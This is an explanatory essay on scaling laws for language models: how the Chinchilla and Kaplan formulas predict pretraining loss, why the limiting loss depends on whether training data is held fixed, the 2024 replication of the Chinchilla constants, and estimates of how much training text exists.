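# Holding training data fixed when forecasting the limits of AI capability, and the case for model size as the scaling variable

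## What a forecast of capability limits is made of

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have been trained further. Language models improve in a fairly regular way as developers make them bigger, train them on more text and use more computation to train them. Forecasters can therefore fit a curve to the performance of existing models, extend it, and see where it levels off. That level is a capability limit, meaning the best performance a given kind of AI system could reach as some input grew without bound while other stated inputs stayed constant.

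A forecast of how good language models could become has to specify which inputs would increase, though this is easy to overlook. A model of unlimited size trained on the text that exists today and a model of today's size trained on unlimited text might not be equally good.

### Limits and dates

The blogger dynomight asks in *First principles on AI scaling* how good language models will get "and how fast". These are separate questions that need different evidence.

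A forecast of a date extrapolates a trend over time. In November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the errors against release dates and fitted two straight lines. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Someone who wants to know when models will reach a given error can extrapolate from the second line if they trust it to continue.

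The lines don't help forecast a limit, because either one would eventually drop below zero if extended, and a prediction error of this kind cannot be negative. They also track change over time, which is not itself an input. A developer may change the model's size, training text and training method between releases, and the slope combines the effects of all these changes. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's numbers but still wanted to see them plotted against training computation.

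A capability limit does not include a date. The claim that models trained on a certain body of text cannot get below a certain error could be true even if nobody ever builds a model that comes close. To estimate when models will approach the limit, a forecaster also needs to forecast how fast developers will increase the input being scaled, which depends on money, chips and electricity.

### Pretraining and its inputs

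In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this stage as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. The two are equivalent because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Post-training follows and consists mainly of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. In that stage, models learn to solve science problems and act as useful assistants, among other things.

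Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a collection of web pages containing about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Training tokens, written D, are all the tokens a model processes in training, including repeats, while unique tokens, U, exclude repeats. One full pass over the data is an epoch, so a model that makes four passes over a trillion unique tokens has U = 1 trillion and D = 4 trillion. Training runs often repeat some sources more than others. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022 on 1.4 trillion tokens, went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through only 13 percent of the available computer code.

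Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and their count, N, is the model's size. At each training step, the model predicts some tokens, and the training procedure compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes. For a standard "dense" model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, there is a handy approximation:

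C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan and colleagues explain where the six comes from. When a model makes a prediction, each of its N parameters is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND over D tokens. This approximation leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the text in view, but it is still accurate. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

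So size, data and compute are not three free choices. Anyone who fixes two of them has fixed the third.

### Loss

Forecasters usually measure how good a model is by its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token of text it was not trained on. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I", the model assigns some probability to "really"; given "I really", it assigns some probability to "like"; and so on. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens.

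Suppose the three probabilities are 0.02, 0.25 and 0.05. The errors are then 3.91, 1.39 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 2.76. The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Papers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. Here it is about 16, so the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

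A model's loss depends on the test text, because some text is much easier to predict. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on a range of sources and reported the results in bits per byte, a related unit that does not depend on how the text is divided into tokens. The result was 0.337 on GitHub code and 0.859 on Hacker News discussions. A forecaster therefore cannot meaningfully compare one developer's loss on code with another's loss on web pages.

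Forecasts predict loss rather than, say, exam scores mostly because loss changes smoothly with scale. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Loss measures prediction, and inferring what a model can do from its loss is a separate step with its own uncertainties.

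### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of size, data or compute. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model its makers built to test their conclusions:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

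With the published constants it reads:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. It exists because language is not fully predictable. After "I really like", a person may name any of many things, and no model can reliably predict which. Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". An E of 1.69 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4, so even a perfect predictor would face, on average, as much uncertainty as in a choice among five or six equally likely tokens.

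The term A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's finite size. Hoffmann and colleagues define it as how far a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the rest of the shortfall, which arises because training stops after a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.

That split into three parts is true by definition. The assumption is that the formula's third part depends only on D, so size and data never interact. dynomight finds it remarkable that anything so simple fits, and there is no deep theory behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues did have some theoretical expectations for the exponents. Results for simple two-layer networks suggest about 0.5 for size, and theory allows at most 0.5 for data. The fitted values are lower, at 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, so real models improve more slowly than exponents of 0.5 would imply.

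The five constants are estimates, found by searching for the values that brought the formula's predictions closest to the observed losses, using a method that gives little weight to outliers. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, revisited them using a partial reconstruction of the original data. The form of the equation has lasted better, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it, along with C ≈ 6ND, as the standard account.

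### Why an asymptote is an extrapolation

Each of the two shrinking terms is a power law, so multiplying the input by a given factor always shrinks the term by the same proportion. Increasing the parameters tenfold cuts the size term to 46 percent of its previous value, whether the model started with a billion parameters or a trillion. Halving the size term takes nearly eight times the parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times the tokens. Each further halving requires adding more parameters or tokens than the last and reduces the term by a smaller amount.

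Each term approaches zero without reaching it as its variable grows, so the total levels off towards a value called the asymptote. The asymptote is E if size and data both grow without bound, but if only size grows, it is E plus the data term at its present value.

Nobody has observed a model at an asymptote, or could. The value comes from the shape of the curve, and the shape is partly the researchers' choice. Kaplan and colleagues, two years before Chinchilla, had fitted a formula with no floor in it. For models limited only by their size they found

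L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

so that every doubling of parameters cuts the whole loss by about 5 percent, for ever. Taken literally, this curve passes 1 nat at 88 trillion parameters and carries on down towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues did not take it literally. They wrote that performance must flatten out before it reaches zero loss, but they also saw no sign of flattening in trends that spanned more than six orders of magnitude. Good data over a very wide range had not been enough to show where the floor was. Hoffmann and colleagues had sound reasons to include one, but its height still depends on how the fitted curve bends far beyond the last data point.

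E also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refits the same formula on C4, a public collection of web pages, and reports an E of about 1.87, with both exponents at 0.353. The values 1.69 and 1.87 are each specific to one corpus, one way of splitting it into tokens and one fitting procedure, so neither is a constant of the English language.

The forecast also depends on extrapolating far beyond the tested range. dynomight notes that approaching the floor would mean going from about 10²² operations, around where researchers had checked the law, to 10³¹. Accuracy has fallen even over much shorter jumps. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but did worse at predicting larger runs when fitted only to the smaller ones, increasingly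 so as the gap in compute grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves noticed a curvature in their results, which made projections from their smallest models differ from projections from their largest.

The formula is weak on this point because it was designed to find how to divide a given compute budget between model size and data to get the lowest loss, which is called the compute-optimal split. The answer was to increase both in about equal proportion, which works out at around 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, and Chinchilla clearly did better. But E, the floor, is the same however the budget is divided, so it doesn't affect the optimal split. Even if the estimate of 1.69 were badly wrong, the recommended split would be the same as long as the other constants were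 unchanged. Chinchilla's success is therefore good evidence about the trade-off between size and data but very little evidence about the floor.

As of December 2026 the floor is still unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists "Unknown floor" among four difficulties that Pachocki raised with his own suggestion that developers agree on limits to perplexity. An asymptote is best read as an estimate of where the curve will level off if it keeps its shape.

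### Two decisions

A forecaster has to decide what to assume about data. Freezing it at some present amount leaves the data term in the limit permanently, while letting it grow lowers the limit but requires explaining where the text will come from. The Chinchilla formula does not settle the choice. The runs behind it used less than one epoch of data, so the number of tokens processed (D) and the number of unique tokens (U) were in effect the same, and the formula does not distinguish ten trillion fresh tokens from one trillion tokens read ten times. That difference matters a great deal once training becomes data-constrained, with unique text rather than compute as the scarce input.

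The other decision is which quantity to extrapolate. "Unlimited compute" is ambiguous until someone specifies how much of it goes into model size and how much into data, though compute seems a natural choice because developers pay for it. dynomight dismisses parameter count because N is just a number someone types in, while people have to obtain data and compute. That fairly describes a developer's problem, but once a forecaster has fixed the data, D, compute can rise only if N does, so model size is the only variable in the formula that can still grow.

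## Why the limit depends on which input is held fixed

The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss for each combination of model size and amount of training data. The loss falls as either input increases, but increasing model size with data held fixed leads to a different limit from increasing data with model size held fixed.

### Three limits from one formula

The formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β has a limit for each choice of what grows:

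- With data fixed and size unbounded, the loss approaches E + B/D^β.
- With size fixed and data unbounded, it approaches E + A/N^α.
- With both unbounded, it approaches E.

Take a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the size term is 406.4/(10¹²)^0.34, or 0.034, and the data term is 410.7/(1.5 × 10¹³)^0.28, or 0.084. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.81. If developers kept the same text and made the model ever larger, the loss would fall towards 1.77. If they kept the same model and gave it ever more text, the loss would fall towards 1.72. (These losses and the others worked out below are fresh calculations from the formulas, not results that the papers report.)

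This model's loss is 0.118 nats above the irreducible loss of 1.69, and unlimited size would remove less than a third of that gap. Someone who forecasts that scaling will bring such a model to 1.69 is assuming unlimited text.

As the model grows, the loss approaches E only if the training data keeps growing too, though the data can grow more slowly. Suppose the amount of text doubles every time the model becomes ten times larger. A model a million times larger is then trained on 64 times as much text, which shrinks the data term from 0.084 to 0.026. With constant text the term would stay at 0.084, so even slow data growth changes the forecast.

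The distinction does not depend on the Chinchilla formula. Kaplan and colleagues made it a requirement for their own two-input formula in 2020. They reasoned that no model could approach the entropy of text if it had only a finite amount to learn from, and that a model of fixed size would run out of capacity. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, proposed a formula that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k:

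L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Its limit is E + (B/D^β)^k when data is fixed, E + (A/N^α)^k when model size is fixed, and E when neither is fixed. The values differ from Chinchilla's because Chinchilla's plain sum is least accurate when model size and data are far out of balance.

The limit for fixed data also requires an assumption about memorization. A huge model that makes many passes over a small body of text can start to memorize it, and its predictions on new text then get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in their account of irreducible loss by taking the amount of data to infinity first and model size second. They noted that training in that order needs no special measures against memorization. A forecaster who fixes the data takes only model size to infinity, and so must assume either a single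 pass over the data or a training method that limits memorization.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

For about two years, developers held data roughly fixed. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. If all three had used the same kind of text as Chinchilla, the published formula would give GPT-3 a loss of 2.002 and Megatron-Turing NLG, with about three times as many parameters, a loss of 1.991, a difference of about 0.01 nats.

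The formula splits up the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla as follows:

- Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, has a size term of 0.052 and a data term of 0.251, for a total of 1.993.
- Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, has a size term of 0.083 and a data term of 0.163, for a total of 1.937.

For an infinitely large model, the size term in the loss formula is zero. Trained on Gopher's data, such a model would reach a loss of 1.69 + 0.251, or 1.941, which is slightly worse than Chinchilla's. By this calculation, no model, however large, could have matched Chinchilla using only Gopher's 300 billion tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist made this argument in 2022 against increasing model size alone.

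The real Chinchilla beat the real Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues measured 67.6 percent against 60.0 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and lower prediction error on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of texts. They cautioned that Chinchilla's larger dataset might have included more of the test text. Chinchilla's training also used a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and stored the parameters more precisely. These changes clearly helped when they tried them on a 680-million-parameter model, so some of Chinchilla's lead came from things other than data.

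The contest could not test the claim about an infinitely large model. That claim depends entirely on the fitted constants, and the margin is only 0.0045 nats. Gopher and Chinchilla are also several times larger than any model used in the fit.

### The replication

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI checked the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they extracted it from a figure in the paper, where each training run appears as a coloured dot. The position of a dot gives the model's size and compute, and its colour gives the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs, dropped five outliers, and fitted the same formula by the same method:

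L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Their constants fit the reconstructed runs much better than the published ones, for two reasons. First, DeepMind's paper rounded the data exponent to 0.28, while its source file contains 0.2849. Because D is so large, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Second, DeepMind's fitting procedure averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before it reached the best fit. DeepMind's authors confirmed this.

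The same fault had produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that DeepMind would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify them. The fault also explained why the published formula disagreed with DeepMind's two other methods. The formula implies that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other methods gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The corrected formula also gives about 20, which is a good reason to prefer the new constants, since the other two methods do not use the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise found that the original advice on splitting a compute budget holds up.

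The limits are less reliable. The table shows both cases under four sets of constants. The last two columns compare Chinchilla with an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens.

| Constants | Size term, 1T parameters | Data term, 15T tokens | Limit with data fixed | Limit with size fixed | Infinite model, Gopher's data | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as printed | 0.034 | 0.084 | 1.774 | 1.724 | 1.941 | 1.937 |
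| DeepMind, unrounded | 0.035 | 0.072 | 1.766 | 1.728 | 1.914 | 1.921 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.032 | 0.032 | 1.849 | 1.850 | 1.949 | 1.974 |
| Same, with the five outliers | 0.034 | 0.014 | 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.01 |

The replication's constants reverse the historical ranking, giving the infinitely large model on Gopher's data a loss of 1.949 against Chinchilla's 1.974. DeepMind's own constants also reverse it when they are not rounded, so the claim that no model of any size could have caught up depended on the third decimal place of an exponent. The infinite model also has the lower loss, 2.00 against 2.02, with the constants that *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* fitted to a different collection of web text.

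E cancels out of this comparison. Chinchilla's finite size puts it at a disadvantage of between 0.081 and 0.085 in all four fits. Its advantage is the drop in the data term from 300 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens, which varies more across the fits. The printed constants give a drop of 0.088, just enough to outweigh the disadvantage, but the unrounded constants give 0.078 and the replication gives 0.057.

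A weaker version of the argument survives. With the replication's constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.000, still worse than Chinchilla's. The formula allows a developer to match Chinchilla on Gopher's data by increasing model size alone, but this would be very inefficient. The model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters, nearly eight times Gopher's size, and almost seven times Chinchilla's training compute.

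For a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the replication makes the two terms nearly equal, so both one-sided limits are about 1.85. A forecaster using the printed constants would conclude that data limits this model much more than size does, while one using the replication would conclude that they limit it about equally. Fixing the data, rather than letting both inputs grow forever, raises the limiting loss by 0.084 nats under the printed constants and by 0.032 under the replication.

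Even 0.032 is uncertain, because the replication's estimate of B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. Putting the five outliers back raises B to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, and cuts the data term at 15 trillion tokens to 0.014. The formula fits these five runs worst, but with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, they are the closest in the dataset to a huge model trained on little text.

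The errors partly cancel, however. A fit in which the data term shrinks faster also tends to have a higher irreducible loss, E, because it has to pass through the same observed losses. E ranges from 1.69 to 1.89 across the four fits, a spread of 0.20. The spread in the limit is 0.14 with data fixed at 15 trillion tokens, and only 0.06 at 300 billion tokens, an amount within the range of the experiments. These fits therefore constrain the limit for a known body of text more tightly than they constrain the irreducible loss, which favours holding data fixed.

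More careful fitting would not remove all of the disagreement. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard method to fit the formula to four collections of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then looked for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute in the data, which is still far short of a limit, the rival fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much compute they predicted a given loss would take. Part of this spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits that were both within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

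### The conflict in the 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues had come across a related problem two years before Chinchilla. They fitted a separate law to each input, including these two for data and compute:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is in petaflop-days here, and one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The data law comes from training a model on subsets of a dataset, each a different size, and stopping each run when loss on unseen text stopped falling. Each run could repeat its text as many times as helped, so the law estimates the lowest loss that any large model can get from a given amount of text. The compute law estimates the lowest loss for a given compute budget, provided the developer divides the budget well and never runs out of fresh text.

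Kaplan and colleagues thought that dividing it well meant spending most of it on size. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about five times larger on only about twice as many tokens. Their formula for the number of tokens was roughly 20 billion × C^0.27. This makes it possible to apply both laws to the same training run:

| Compute, petaflop-days | Tokens used | Loss by the compute law | Lowest possible loss by the data law |
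|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The last row is impossible because it would require a model to reach a loss of 1.33 using text from which no model can get below 1.49. At least one of the laws has to fail by the time the two curves cross.

Kaplan and colleagues noted this themselves. They put the crossing at around 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, and warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. If the runs used twice as many tokens, the crossing would move to more than ten times the compute.

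"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also speculates that the two laws may cross at the point where models have learned everything that text can reliably teach them. If so, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, and the crossing would give a floor for the loss even though neither law includes one. The idea is clever, but the crossing depends on how the developer splits the budget between model size and data, which has no effect on the entropy of language.

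Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict in models that predict images. They remarked that some crossing was inevitable, because power laws are straight lines on a logarithmic graph and two such lines with different slopes must meet. They hypothesised that small models learn only part of the useful information in each piece of data on the first pass. Larger models would learn more of it, so for a while a developer could make up for a shortage of data by adding parameters. Once a model learned nearly everything on the first pass, adding parameters would no longer help much, and the loss could fall only as fast as the data law allows. As evidence, they observed that the learning curves of larger models approached the data law without passing it.

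On this account, the compute law accurately described a period when data was not yet the main constraint. No one could have predicted from the compute measurements that this period would end.

Hoffmann and colleagues later found a flaw in the recommended split. Training procedures normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same adjustment schedule for every run and read off losses partway through. Those losses were higher than properly scheduled short runs would have reached, which contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than data. When Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, they found that tokens should grow roughly as C^0.5. Under that plan, the lowest loss the 2020 data law allows falls as C^−0.0475, almost in parallel with the compute law's C^−0.050, and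 the crossing moves far beyond any practical budget.

The Chinchilla formula also avoids the conflict by construction. It includes both model size and data, and it puts the loss of any finite model above the limit for its data by exactly A/N^α. The formula therefore cannot predict a loss below that limit, however badly someone estimates the constants, so its consistency is not evidence that its limits are right.

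A similar formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives a very different answer for a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. It predicts a loss of 1.38, which unlimited text would lower only to 1.37, while unlimited size would lower it to 1.02. These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's because the text and tokens differ, but the relative importance of the two inputs can. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data." For the same model, the printed Chinchilla constants make data the more important input, and the replication makes the two about equal.

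A forecaster who extrapolates along one axis can at least work out how much of every other input the extrapolated systems would use, and check whether that amount is enough for the predicted loss. This check exposed the 2020 conflict, and it can matter sooner than expected. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away. Two years later DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about 6,800 petaflop-days, two-thirds of the compute at which they had estimated the crossing would occur, and gave it more than six times as much text as it would have had under their plan.

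## Deciding whether to hold training data fixed or let it grow

The Chinchilla formula reduces a model's training data to a single number, D, the number of tokens. A forecaster who holds D constant while models grow still has to say what developers may do with the text. Developers might replace poor pages with good ones while keeping the number of tokens the same, and it is not obvious whether the data would still count as fixed.

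### Four meanings of "fixed data"

The phrase can mean any of these:

- Every future model trains on the same corpus, document for document.
- The number of unique tokens stays the same, but developers may pick better ones.
- The standard of selection stays the same. Developers apply today's filters to as much text as they can get.
- Developers use only text that people wrote. They may use any amount and select it in any way, but they may not add text that a model generated.

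Suppose a developer has trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3 in 2024, and keeps making its models larger. If the corpus is fixed, the data term stays the same. If only the token count is fixed, better selection might make each token as useful as two of the old ones (an illustrative factor). If only the filter is fixed, the developer can apply it to the whole indexed web, the part that search engines cover. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, so a filter that keeps a fifth would leave 100 trillion. If the only requirement is that people wrote the text, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens, a figure that allows for several passes over the same text.

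| What stays fixed | Tokens in the formula | Limit, DeepMind's printed constants | Limit, *Chinchilla Scaling* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 15 trillion | 1.774 | 1.849 |
| The number of unique tokens | 15 trillion, worth 30 trillion | 1.759 | 1.842 |
| The standard of selection | 100 trillion | 1.739 | 1.833 |
| Human authorship | 300 trillion | 1.726 | 1.828 |

The spread between the limits in each column is about four-fifths of the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, and more than half of the difference between holding the data at 15 trillion tokens and letting it grow forever.

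A developer with 15 trillion tokens of training data has used only a small part of the web, so its training sets could grow for years even if nobody wrote another word. A forecaster can easily confuse the amount of text on the web with the amount used in training, and might conclude that training sets will stay at 15 trillion tokens because people add little text to the web each year.

### The case for a constant

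Web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute that developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). Over five years, these rates would multiply compute by about 1,000 and web text by 1.16. Under the Chinchilla rule, tokens should grow with the square root of compute, so developers would want about 32 times as much text.

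Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, made the same point at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. He said that "the data is not growing because we have but one internet", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He compared pretraining data to a fossil fuel and predicted that pretraining in its present form would end.

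These arguments apply in full only once developers have used most of the available text. But holding data fixed is useful even while text is plentiful, because it isolates the effect of model size. If a forecast lets size and data grow together and turns out too optimistic, the mistake could be about either one. Researchers can check a forecast that holds data fixed by training increasingly large models on the same text.

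Letting data grow also requires a forecast of how much usable text developers will have. A revision moved the best-known forecast of this kind by four years.

### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) made that forecast, which was revised in 2024. The revised version projects the stock of public human-written text and the size of the largest training sets, and estimates when the two will meet.

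Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of text starting from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They also estimated how much text internet users upload, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including closed platforms that search engines mostly can't reach.

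They found the growth rate of the stock harder to estimate. Google's index seemed to have stayed about the same size for a decade, even though people keep making new pages, while internet traffic was growing by 24 percent a year in 2016. They settled on a range of 0 to 10 percent a year. That range includes both the 3 percent above and Epoch AI's projection that the indexed web will grow by half by 2030, or about 7 percent a year.

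They then adjusted the stock for quality and repetition. Much web text is junk, and they judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of what remains after removing duplicates without making their models much worse. A model can also train on the same text several times, so they allowed repetition to multiply the stock by up to five.

For the size of training sets, they used two projections and gave them equal weight. One extends the historical trend. Among about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest had reached about 10 trillion tokens. The other starts from projected compute. If developers use 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20, and so

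D = √(20C/6)

In the median projection, training sets become as large as the effective stock of data in 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. Training a compute-optimal model on that whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

The date when the stock of text runs out also depends on how much developers "overtrain", or train a smaller model on more text than Chinchilla's ratio. Many do this because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they use five times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla's ratio, the stock runs out in 2027, and if they use a hundred times as many, it would have run out in 2025.

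The original 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It put the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that good data was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Epoch AI attributes the change to two later findings. Carefully filtered web pages trained better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

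The estimate rose because researchers changed their minds about which text was good enough and how often a model could reuse it. The web had hardly grown in those two years. Someone who had fixed "the available high-quality text" in 2022 would have chosen an amount 10 to 25 times too low by 2024 standards.

Epoch AI's estimates get much larger once they include other media. In a separate 2024 analysis of how far training could scale, Epoch AI projected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations. The internet has perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, these would add roughly 400 trillion tokens, while audio would add much less. To reach the top of the range, one has to assume about 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video,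 a doubling of both by 2030, a filter that keeps a fifth of the total, and ten passes over what remains. Without the repeated passes, the total would be about 2.4 quadrillion tokens. It is also unclear how much images help a model reason or predict text, and Epoch AI called data the most uncertain of the four constraints it studied.

The fiftyfold range in estimates of available data makes little difference to a forecast of the limit on loss. If a token of video were worth as much as a token of text, the data term in the Chinchilla formula would be 0.034 at the bottom of the range and 0.011 at the top. With the replication's constants, it would be 0.010 and 0.002. Both differences are far smaller than the 0.20 spread in estimates of E. The amount of data matters more when forecasting a date, or the largest training run that developers could usefully do.

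### What developers trained on in 2026

The 2024 interval was still in general use in 2026. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* cites it from that year's AI Index Report, and 姚 (2026) repeats it in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily.

Disclosed training sets had grown since Llama 3, but more slowly than the old trend. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the two versions of its V4 model on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The chipmaker NVIDIA used 20 trillion for the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. If training sets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached about 58 trillion by 2026. The developers of some of the largest models don't disclose the size of their training sets, so the real maximum may be higher.

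These figures count all tokens processed, including repeats. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), a public record of dataset sizes, counts only unique data points, so a forecaster who mixes the two kinds of number could mistake repetition for growth in the data. In the data list in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), for example, one specialised collection of 271 billion tokens appears five times, so it accounts for 1.35 trillion of the roughly 23 trillion tokens in the run.

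The same list shows that synthetic text has become common. Its largest NVIDIA code collection includes 180 billion tokens of actual code and more than 400 billion tokens that models wrote, such as questions and answers, code reviews and translations between programming languages. NVIDIA reports that its own additions for Nemotron 3 Ultra included 173 billion tokens of newer code from GitHub, 35 billion synthetic tokens based on wikis, and 4 billion tokens of synthetic legal text. The GitHub update, which brought the code up to September 2025, is less than 1 percent of the 20 trillion tokens in the training run.

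Only some of what appears on the web adds to the supply of training data. DeepSeek, for example, filtered out pages that looked auto-generated or templated. The supply is also much smaller for some languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

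Governments and companies can pay for new text, but buying enough to matter for pretraining is hard. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is about as much text as Common Crawl contains, the public archive of web pages that most open training sets draw on.

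### How much better selection is worth

Token counts don't measure quality, and better text may have contributed more to recent progress than better models did. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two effects. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public text corpus and an open recipe for building a model, which includes the architecture, optimizer and learning rate schedule. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The 2019 corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, corpora such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole internet and used far more elaborate filters, some of which were models trained to predict which text would improve performance.

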